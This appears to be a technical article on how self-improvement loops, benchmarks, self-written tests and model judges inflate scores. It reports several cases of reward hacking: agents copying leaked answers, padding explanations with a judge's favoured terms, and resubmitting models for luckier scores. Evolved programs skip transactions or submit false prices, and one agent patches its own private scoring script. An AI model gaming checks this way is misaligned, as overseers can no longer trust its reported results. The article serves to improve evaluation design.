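One of the selection tasks had a faulty private scoring script that crashed on every test case if a solution failed just one. The step-85 agent contains a small patch that prevents this, which the outer agent described as "a narrow, low-risk intervention". Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it.

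The repair was useful, since a solution that passes 49 of 50 tests should not score zero. But it is weak evidence of honesty, because the honest repair also raised the score. It also shows that the separation was incomplete in two ways. The outer agent must have learned that the private script was crashing, which a grade alone would not reveal. And the patch was part of the research agent's code, so a candidate could affect how its own private evaluation ran. Code with that access might be able to count failed tests as passes.

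The patch also makes the grades harder to compare. The step-85 agent ran with it, while the starting agent and the human-engineered agent apparently did not. The paper doesn't report how much the patch added to the step-85 agent's grade. In a benchmark of 20 tasks, for example, raising one task's score from 0 to 0.8 would add 0.04 to the average. That is more than half of the total rise and more than the step-85 agent's lead over the human-engineered one. The outside benchmarks used different tasks, so the patch should not affect those results.

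The repair should have been left to an engineer, as with the bug-fixing agent's test runner. The engineer would then have to regrade the incumbent and the human-engineered agent with the repaired script.

### Separate tests for searching, choosing and checking

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) documents a stricter division. In this follow-up study, Anthropic's agents searched for ways to reduce misbehaviour in language models.

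| Purpose | AIDE² | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Guide the search | Public scores | Three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour |
| Choose the winner | Private grade, which the outer agent sees | Held-out benchmark, which no agent sees |
| Check the winner | Four outside benchmarks | Petri, an automated audit that invents new conversations |

The agents in the second study knew the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator returned only summary scores. A different user account owned the held-out data, and the agents' processes had no permission to read it. After the search, the researchers picked the leading method with the best held-out score. Chen and colleagues point out that this choice turns the held-out benchmark into a validation set, so they treat Petri, which played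 no part in choosing a method, as the final test. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every kind of misbehaviour in Petri's audits.

Even under this arrangement, luck could affect the visible scores. Of the 39 cheating attempts the monitor caught, 26 were resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a higher score, and one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard. In later experiments with larger models, the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri could no longer serve as the held-out test.

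## Does re-scoring on fresh tasks correct an inflated score?

Re-scoring a loop's winning candidate on fresh tasks can correct for two causes of an inflated score. The first is *selection luck*, the excess in the winner's score that comes from keeping the best of many candidates when every score contains some random error. Resubmitting the same model can raise its score for the same reason, and some of Anthropic's agents did this in the hope of a higher score. The second cause is that the winner may have adapted to the particular tasks the loop kept using.

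### How lucky is the best of 100?

Suppose a loop tests 100 bug-fixing agents, each of which would fix 40% of all possible bugs. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 38% and 42%. The highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring agent appears to fix 45% of bugs, 5 points more than it really does. With ten agents the excess would be about 3 points, and with 1,000 about 6.5.

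A second, independent measurement of the winner is just as noisy, but nobody picked it for being high, so on average it gives the true 40%. The bias comes back if the engineer re-scores the top ten agents and reports the best of the new scores. The engineer can use the new scores to choose the winner, but then needs to measure that agent again to get the figure to report.

A standard error of 0.02 requires testing on about 600 bugs. With only 50 bugs it would be about 0.07, and the best of 100 equal agents could appear to fix 57% of bugs. This inflation is smaller when all the agents are tested on the same 50 bugs, because an easy set raises all their scores alike.

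Running the winner again on the same 50 bugs removes only the luck that comes from random choices during a run. An agent whose methods happen to suit those bugs will do well on them again, so the engineer needs new bugs.

### When to re-score

Scoring the bug-fixing agent on 50 bugs costs up to $100, so a search of 100 rounds costs up to $10,000. The table shows how much re-scoring would add to that cost if ten candidates beat the incumbent during the search and the archive keeps every agent.

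| Schedule | Extra evaluations | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once at the end, for the winner and the starting agent | 2 | $200 |
| Before each promotion, for the challenger and the incumbent | 20 | $2,000 |
| Every 25 rounds, for the whole archive | 250 | $25,000 |

Re-scoring on fresh tasks at the end corrects the reported result, but it can't recover a better agent that the loop discarded earlier. AIDE²'s outside benchmarks and Anthropic's test of its agents' methods on maths and coding were both checks of this kind.

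Re-scoring before each promotion also improves the search, because an incumbent with a lucky score can keep out better agents. Suppose the incumbent's true score is 0.40 but its recorded score is 0.45. With a standard error of 0.02, a new agent with a true score of 0.43 beats the recorded score only 16% of the time. If both agents are scored afresh, the better one wins about 86% of the time. The winner's fresh score is still slightly too high on average, since a challenger advances only when it does well, so the engineer should reserve another batch of tasks for the final report.

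Re-scoring the whole archive matters in loops such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent that scored well by luck may have many descendants. Re-scoring only the top ten agents every 25 rounds would cost $4,000 instead of $25,000.

Re-scoring also uses up tasks. Once a batch of tasks has influenced which agents the loop keeps, it is no longer fresh, so ten promotion checks of 50 bugs each require 500 new bugs.

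### Comparing scores from different batches

A harder batch of tasks can make an agent seem to have regressed. Suppose an agent improved from 30% to 45% on the old bugs and fixes 36% of a fresh batch. If the starting agent fixes only 24% of the fresh batch, the gain there is 12 percentage points, compared with 15 on the old bugs. Comparing 36% with the old 30% baseline would suggest a gain of only 6 points, mostly because the fresh bugs are harder.

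The engineer should therefore score the starting agent and the new agent on the same batch and compare them bug by bug. In a fresh batch of 50, the new agent might fix eight bugs that the starting agent missed, and miss two that the starting agent fixed. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the engineer would want to test both on more bugs before drawing a conclusion.

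Scores also stop being comparable when the testing software changes. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page describing the research group Epoch AI's own runs of that benchmark, records a major upgrade to the software on 12 February 2026. New tools, environments and token limits raised scores significantly, although the problems were the same. Epoch AI re-ran key models and left the older results out of its default graph.

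### Forty repeats of each search

*Evolution or Illusion?*, published by IBM researchers in September 2026, shows how much a reported winner can depend on the number of attempts. It compares three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX (which also evolves its rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (which moves effort towards directions that are producing gains). Each strategy ran 40 times on each of five tasks, for 200 rounds per run, with GPT-5 mini as the proposer.

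The researchers then calculated the best score to expect from a given number of runs and rounds. The table shows the results for two of the tasks, with ranks in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (score × 1,000) | EvoX | 1.19 (3) | 1.82 (1) |
| Cloudcast (score × 1,000) | OpenEvolve | 1.33 (2) | 1.52 (3) |
| Cloudcast (score × 1,000) | AdaEvolve | 1.50 (1) | 1.59 (2) |
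| Transaction scheduling | EvoX | 4,255 (2) | 4,386 (3) |
| Transaction scheduling | OpenEvolve | 4,229 (3) | 4,973 (2) |
| Transaction scheduling | AdaEvolve | 4,766 (1) | 21,277 (1) |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with 40 runs. Longer runs did not always help. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve did best with 40 rounds per run, and the researchers recommend spending the rest of the budget on more runs.

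The Cloudcast evaluator always gives the same program the same score, so its scores contain no random error. The transaction-scheduling evaluator draws a new random workload for each evaluation, so candidates are scored on different tasks. A mediocre program that draws an easy workload can replace a better program. *Evolution or Illusion?* re-evaluates the best program from each run, which removes the luck from the reported score but can't restore programs that the search has already discarded.

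Re-evaluation also left the top score of 21,277 in place. It belongs to the program that skips 99 of every 100 transactions, a trick that works on any workload. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 of 300 transactions, while EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and came last.

The incomplete schedules probably distorted the single-run results too. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs scheduled one transaction per workload. If both scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and that average would move AdaEvolve from first place to last.

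In a follow-up from October, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same researchers ran the programs again and counted only complete schedules. They compared each strategy with independent sampling, in which the model writes programs from the task description without seeing earlier attempts. With equal spending on tokens, AdaEvolve's best score had been 5.06 times that of independent sampling, but it was 1.02 times when only complete schedules counted.

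Running a program again does not correct an inflated score on Cloudcast, because the evaluator calculates a plan's cost from network data that the candidate itself submits. If the candidate submits prices that are too low, every run produces the same false cost. The researchers caught this only by comparing the submitted network with the real one, after which EvoX's advantage over independent sampling fell from 8% to 5%. EvoX's first place in the September study may therefore be partly due to false prices.

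### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A fixed test can lose its value even when no single loop overuses it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 real bugs and selected 500. It became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

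OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

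Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

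A self-improvement loop that rewrites an agent's code doesn't change what the underlying model remembers, so the starting agent also benefits from this kind of leakage. But a new prompt that helps the model recall an old fix would raise the score, and the loop would keep that prompt as if it had made the agent better at fixing bugs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it lost its usefulness faster. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation because so many tasks were broken. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

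Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. An engineer can do the same for a self-improvement loop. If the evaluator has stored each agent's result on every task, it can recompute all the scores without the faulty tasks and without rerunning any agent.

### Where fresh tasks come from

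| Source | Supply | What the search can still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Newly published problems | Limited by how fast people publish them | Habits of the sites they come from; problems that resemble old ones |
| Procedural generator | Practically unlimited | The generator's fixed distribution |
| New real workloads | Limited by how fast the system collects them | Patterns that hold now but may change |
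| Opponent that searches for hard cases | Limited by computing time | Weaknesses that the opponent can't express or doesn't find |

LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests, and SWE-rebench collects recent tasks from software projects. Both record dates, so an engineer can choose problems newer than the model's training data. An agent with internet access may still find the published solutions. New problems also arrive too slowly for a loop that scores thousands of candidates in a week, so they are better suited to a final check than to scoring every round.

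A *procedural generator* is a program that creates tasks at random. It could supply a million new lists for the sorting routine, but they would all share the generator's limits, such as a range of 0 to 999. New real workloads, such as next month's customer data, have no such artificial limit, but they can still have lasting patterns. If customers never send negative numbers, testing on their data won't show whether the routine sorts negative numbers correctly.

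### Searching for hard cases during the run

The Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and AIDE² score their agents on fixed sets of tasks. CompoundingKernel also checks each new best kernel on other sizes, and two other systems search for difficult tasks while the loop runs.

*AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written original. The tool reads the evaluator's code to find what can vary in a workload, and a language model works out which values are valid. Separate agents then look for crashes, slow execution, high memory use and poor solutions. The tool runs both programs on every workload it tests for a weakness, so a workload that is hard for both does not count against the evolved one.

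The researchers tested 30 evolved programs and found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the evolved program was much slower on some workload, in 11 it used much more memory, in seven it failed to run properly, and in six its solutions were worse. One load balancer worked in batches of 20 but never listed more candidates than there were model components, so it crashed on a workload with eight components and 288 places to fill.

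Zhou and colleagues also put the tool inside an AdaEvolve loop that used Claude Opus 4.6. After each new candidate, the tool ran a 100-iteration search for weaknesses. If it found one, the candidate lost 100 points and the model received the workload as feedback. The table shows the scores on the original workloads.

| Task | Human program | Ordinary loop | Loop with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 21.89 |
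| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 2,832 |
| Load balancing | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.153 |
| Reordering data for prompt caching | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Cloudcast (cost, lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

The improvement disappeared on Prism and fell from 49% to 3.9% on transaction scheduling, but it grew on load balancing. The drops don't prove the original gains were false, because the rule penalises a program for being much slower on a single unusual workload, even if it is better on all the common ones. A company that never sees such workloads might reasonably prefer that program.

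The tool found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the loop had selected those programs for passing the same tool's checks. Another search method, or workloads collected later, would give a more independent test. Even when the prompt warned the model about the four kinds of weakness, the tool found all four across the resulting programs.

Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, let the tasks evolve as well. Their system, ASRO, maintains a pool of solvers and a pool of generators, which are programs that create problems. It works in rounds:

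1. ASRO scores every solver on problems from every generator. A solver's score is its *gap*, the percentage by which its solution is worse than a reference solution.
2. It calculates the mixture of generators that is hardest for the current solvers, and the mixture of solvers that copes best with the current generators.
3. A language model searches for a new solver that does well against the generator mixture, and for a new generator that is hard for the solver mixture.
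4. ASRO adds both programs to their pools and starts the next round.

Because every solver faces every generator, a harder generator doesn't make new solvers look worse than old ones. The pools also keep the search from cycling, where a solver learns to handle the latest generator but forgets an earlier one.

After eight rounds, the researchers compared ASRO with the same search method trained on one fixed generator. They measured the average gap on separate test problems, where lower is better.

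| Test | Fixed generator | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Packing items into bins, similar to the fixed generator's problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Packing a hard set of items, smallest first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Shortest round trip, randomly placed cities | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Shortest round trip, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, a varied public set | 25.71% | 13.65% |

On the hard packing set, the solver trained on a fixed generator did no better than a textbook rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. ASRO also did better when both methods had the same running time. Training on a hand-made mixture of city layouts helped, as did a version that kept only the latest solver and generator, but neither matched the full system.

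Scores can still be gamed under co-evolution. A generator scores higher when the gap between the solver's answer and a reference value is larger, and for some packing problems that reference is a theoretical minimum that may be unreachable. A generator could therefore raise its score by creating problems where this minimum is far too low, even if the solver's answer is nearly perfect. Hard problems may also be unlike any that occur in practice. ASRO keeps some ordinary cases in training by always drawing a small share of its problems from the original fixed generator.

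## Can a loop rely on tests it writes itself?

Most programming tasks come without tests, so there is no list of inputs and correct outputs to check a program against. Writing tests by hand is slow, but a language model can write a hundred in minutes, so many loops let the model write its own. A test at least requires running the code, whereas a model can give its opinion of a program without running it.

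A test consists of an input and an expected output. Running the code reliably shows what a program does with the input, but when a model writes the test, the expected output depends on the model's interpretation of the task, which may be wrong. Suppose an engineer wants customer names in alphabetical order. Python's standard sort puts all capital letters before all small ones, so "Zoe" comes before "adam". If the model doesn't account for this, it may write a program that puts Zoe first and a test with the same wrong order as its expected output, so the program passes.

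The main designs differ in how much comes from outside the model.

| Design | From outside the model | From the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written before the code | Task description, interpreter | Expected outputs |
| Agreement between many programs and many tests | Task description, interpreter | Expected outputs and the vote |
| Coder and tester trained together | Task descriptions, interpreter, some trusted tests | Additional tests |
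| Model proposes tasks, and running code gives the answers | Interpreter | Tasks |
| Majority vote as the answer key | At most the questions | Answers, and sometimes the questions too |

### How much a pass proves

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and the 60 correct ones all pass the tests. The tests catch 90% of the 40 wrong ones, so four wrong programs also pass. Of the 64 programs that pass, 60 are correct, or about 94%.

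Now suppose that 20 of the wrong programs are wrong because of one misconception, such as the one about capital letters, and that the tests contain the same mistake. All 20 pass. The tests still catch 18 of the other 20, or 45% of all 40 wrong programs. Of the 82 programs that pass, 60 are correct, so confidence that a passing program is correct falls to about 73%.

Writing more tests barely helps. Even if the extra tests caught every wrong program except those with the misconception, 80 programs would pass and confidence in a passing program would be 75%. The calculation is also optimistic, because tests that require Zoe to come first would reject the correct programs.

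### Writing the tests first

A model's tests catch fewer faults when it has already written a faulty program for the task. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. They kept the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code exposed 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

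If 60% of programs are correct and correct programs always pass, tests that catch 25% of faulty programs give the engineer 67% confidence that a passing program is correct. A catch rate of 14% gives 64%. Both are close to the 60% the engineer would have without any tests. Ordinary bugs should be easier to catch, because for each task Konstantinou and colleagues chose the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests.

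A model can invent requirements when it writes tests, even if it works from the task description. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that between 14% and 22% of the tests from four models asserted behaviour the model had made up. The rates were similar whether the model worked from the code or from a description.

An early loop of this kind shows that self-written tests can vary widely in reliability. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write up to six tests per problem. When a program failed, the model wrote a short explanation of the mistake and tried again with that explanation in its prompt. The loop stopped when every test passed.

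Accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. Of the programs that passed the loop's own tests, only 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP. Programs that failed those tests on MBPP were correct 59% of the time, so the loop often tried to repair working code.

Imperfect tests were still better than none. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. A version of the loop that revised its programs without running tests solved only 52%.

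### Agreement between programs and tests

On HumanEval problems, *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the effect of bad tests by generating many programs and many tests and looking for agreement among them.

1. The model writes 100 programs for a problem and, separately, up to 500 tests.
2. The interpreter runs every program on every test.
3. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group.
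4. Each group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. The method returns any program from the group with the highest score.

In one problem, a group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298 (61 × 218). A group of 30 programs that mishandled a boundary case passed 226 tests but scored only 6,780 (30 × 226), so ranking the groups by passed tests alone would have put the wrong one first.

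With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% and on MBPP from 58.1% to 67.7%. These gains are real because the benchmarks' own tests determined the final accuracy. On much harder contest problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely agree with each other. Both assumptions fail when the model misreads the task. One problem asked for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs used the sum of the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138), while three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474 (3 × 158). With a weaker model, CodeT chose a wrong program in 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems even though a correct one was available. Chen and colleagues attribute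 about 80% of these cases to the model misunderstanding the problem description.

CodeGen, an open model, reached 36.7% on HumanEval with its own tests and 47.7% with tests written by code-davinci-002, a stronger model. Some of that gain may come from the two models having different misconceptions, which lets one model's tests catch the other's mistakes, and some may come from the tests being better overall.

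### When more tests make the choice worse

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a large number of self-written tests will favour a correct program over a wrong one. The answer depends on

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

- p is the share of tests that are correct.
- a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
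- b is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

Correct programs are assumed to pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one, so μ is the correct program's average pass rate minus the wrong program's. If μ is positive, adding tests makes it increasingly certain that the correct program will be chosen.

Suppose 70% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then the correct program's pass rate exceeds a wrong program's by μ = 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39, and a modest number of tests is usually enough to identify the correct program. With a shared misconception, perhaps only 40% of tests are correct and wrong programs pass half of each kind. Then μ = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. The wrong program passes 50% of the tests and the correct one 40%, so selecting by pass rate over a thousand tests would choose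 the wrong program almost every time.

### The incentive to write easy tests

If a loop rewards an agent for passing its own tests, the agent can raise its score by making the tests easier. For example, an agent that passes 17 of 20 tests scores 85%, but it would score 100% if it deleted the three it failed.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a loop in which the model writes tests first and may revise both the code and the tests after a failure. Revising the tests is sensible when a test is wrong, as many were on MBPP, but it also lets the agent turn a failure into a pass without fixing the program. An engineer who uses this design for scoring should freeze the tests before the first program runs and keep them outside the editable region.

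Separating the coder from the tester removes the direct incentive to write weak tests, but the tester still needs a sensible reward. If it earns points whenever correct programs pass, it can write tests that almost any program passes, such as checking only that the output is a list. Rewarding it whenever programs fail lets it write tests that require impossible outputs.

CURE, the training method that Wang and colleagues built on their formula, combines the two aims. One model writes both the programs and the tests, 16 of each per problem. Trusted external tests first sort the programs into correct and wrong ones. A generated test that passes every correct program earns a point for each wrong program it catches. A test that rejects even one correct program loses a point for each wrong program it lets through.

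The researchers compared the full reward with a simpler one for tests that all correct programs pass. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones under the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under the full reward.

CURE's two larger models improved on five coding benchmarks by an average of 5.3 percentage points when writing one program, and by 9.0 points when choosing among 16 programs with 16 self-written tests. Training required no correct programs as examples, but it did require trusted tests for 4,500 problems. Tests written by a CURE-trained model later worked about as well as trusted tests for training another model, so a model that writes tests may need trusted tests only during its own training.

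Other systems use separate models to write the tests and the code. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, which trains one model to write tests that catch a second model's bugs, while the second learns to pass those tests. A small model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1.

An engineer can also check tests against programs with known faults. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs agents' tests on deliberately broken code, so adding irrelevant tests earns no credit. Stronger models wrote fewer but more precise tests. For the routine that sorts names, the engineer could plant one fault that drops repeated names and another that returns an empty list, and require the tests to catch both. But tests that do so may still wrongly expect Zoe before adam, unless the engineer has thought of that mistake too.

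### Letting the interpreter supply the answers

A loop can avoid guessing expected outputs if it uses only questions that can be answered by running code. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model proposes tasks and learns to solve them.

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice and discards the task if it crashes or gives two different outputs.
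3. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. In the last case, half the examples stay hidden.
4. Python checks the answer. The solver earns a point if it is correct. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always or never succeeds.

A shared misconception cannot corrupt this answer key. If the model believes that Python puts adam before Zoe, the interpreter marks its prediction wrong.

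A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way improved its average score on outside coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that agents trained to search for information using questions proposed by a model matched or beat supervised ones.

Running a program in Python shows what it does, but not whether anyone wanted that program. The engineer therefore can't use the same method to decide whether capital letters should matter in customer names. The proposer can also earn points for useless tasks. For example, it could write a program that scrambles a number through long arithmetic and reports only whether the result is even. A solver that guesses is right half the time, so the proposer earns 0.5 even though the solver learns nothing.

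### Majority vote as the answer key

For many questions, no program computes the answer, so a loop can instead ask the model many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This often works for choosing an answer, since mistakes tend to vary more than correct solutions, but training the model on the most common answer is riskier.

Suppose a model answers a maths question with 12 in 40% of attempts and with the correct answer, 15, in 35%. The vote usually favours 12, so training makes 12 more common, which makes the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 100%, whether or not it is correct.

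Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter maths model. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and each answer that matched the majority earned a point. The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on separate competition questions with known answers.

The method roughly doubled accuracy at its peak, and on two of the training sets it matched training with correct answers. On the third and hardest set, with about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment because the model had learned to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question, which made the vote unanimous.

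*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) documents an even plainer case, in which a smaller model trained on science questions correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers received full reward.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the outside questions. It trains two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one. The Solver trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one, which is used as the correct answer.

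A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.6% to 49.1% on outside maths benchmarks over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. The researchers compared the Solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's on 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and the share that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions had become harder, and the Challenger's reward favours questions on which the Solver's vote is least reliable.

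Even so, after three rounds R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on maths with all four models that Huang and colleagues compared. R-Zero trains on maths and Absolute Zero on code, so training on the subject being tested can help more for a while, even with a less reliable answer key.

### A small outside test set

Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to delay or prevent the collapse without using known correct answers. The first used the original model's majority answers as a fixed answer key, so the key could not drift as the model trained. This kept training stable and reached about the same accuracy. The second trained the model only on the third of problems where its answers agreed most. Neither method corrects the original model's majority answer when it is wrong.

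They also held back 1% of the hardest training set, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on all the other benchmarks was then close to its best. So a few trusted answers, though far too few to train the model, were enough to show when the vote had stopped being useful.

An engineer can audit self-written tests in the same way, by checking 50 programs that passed. Under the earlier calculation, about three should be wrong if the tests are independent of the programs, and about 13 if they share the misconception. If the count is closer to 13, more tests from the same model won't help, and the engineer should look for a mistake the wrong programs share.

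## Can a model's judgement serve as the score?

Self-written tests work only when the task has an answer that a program can compare. Suppose the engineer now wants a loop to improve the documentation of the sorting routine. No test can tell whether an explanation is clear, so the engineer asks a language model to grade it. Such a *model judge* can produce a score in several ways:

- It grades each candidate against a rubric, a written list of criteria, for example with 1 to 5 points for clarity.
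- It reads two candidates side by side and picks the better one.
- It compares the candidate with a reference answer and decides whether the two mean the same thing.

A judge that is usually right can still lead a loop to accept more bad changes than good ones. Suppose 5% of proposed changes improve the documentation, and the judge gives the right verdict on 90% of changes, good or bad. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 45 of the 50 real improvements and 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of the accepted changes improve nothing.

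Judges also tend to repeat their errors. A judge that favours a confident tone will probably favour it again in the next round. Re-scoring removes random errors but not this kind, so the loop can make the tone a little more confident each time.

### Eleven failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment. It lists eleven ways the scores went wrong.

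The strangest failure occurred in a loop that rewrote a model judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code repositories closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without any ratings, and the software that read its replies silently filled in a 3 for every repository. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop promoted the broken prompt.

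For example, suppose experts rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge rates them 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge is off by 1 point on average. Rating every repository 3 would be off by only 0.5, even though it wouldn't distinguish better repositories from worse ones. The engineer can prevent this by failing any candidate whose ratings are missing.

In another case, agents that reviewed contracts could open files left in their workspaces from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. The agents copied these answers and scored 100% on a suite of 47 cases. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the file tools, the score fell to 68.1%. Cheating runs on five other suites also scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean scores may be slightly too low, because in one suite four cases timed out when the agent kept calling tools it no longer had.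 Even a perfect judge would have passed the copied answers, because they matched the reference.

One loop found a weakness in the judge itself. The agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and the judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain terms, so the loop made the agent open every explanation with a set passage full of them. This raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not improve the work, and the agent was no more accurate at finding bad clauses. The original 23.1% may have been too low, since a judge of this kind also failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase.

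Loops also followed errors in the reference answers. In one reference answer, a data bug labelled an agreement as compliant with the rules, although it lacked required tax clauses. The judge therefore counted the agent's correct objection as a mistake, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

### Could a better rubric fix the judge?

The code judge scored code too highly. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load, while a human expert gave the service 1. It also gave a 4 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded errors, and described the error handling as defensive.

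Wahi tried to correct the judge in six rounds, each time comparing its ratings with reference ratings for 54 repositories.

| Round | Judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
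| 5 | Maximum scores for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change helped. A language model writes its answer in order, so a judge that states the score first may then produce reasons to fit it. Wahi concludes that constraining the judge's output works better than giving it more advice. This is plausible, but the change beat the original rubric by only three repositories in a single run. A model also supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories, after researchers had tuned it to match senior engineers' ratings on the other 15.

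A judge tuned on a few examples can also overfit to them. One prompt matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full set.

### Taking the final decision away from the judge

Wahi's remedy, a system called PROCTOR, keeps the model judge but lets mechanical checks overrule it. PROCTOR divides the work between an orchestrator, which can run evaluations and change files, and three models that can only read and write text.

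1. The orchestrator splits the cases once into training cases and hidden cases. The split stays fixed for the whole run.
2. The Critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not write any prompt text.
3. The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small patch for the agent's prompt. It cannot test or apply the patch.
4. The orchestrator runs mechanical checks. A patch may normally add one example and make two edits. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must still have a valid structure and the same output format.
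5. The Teacher, a model judge, decides whether the patch is concise, workable and likely to help on new cases. Its approval cannot rescue a patch that failed step 4.
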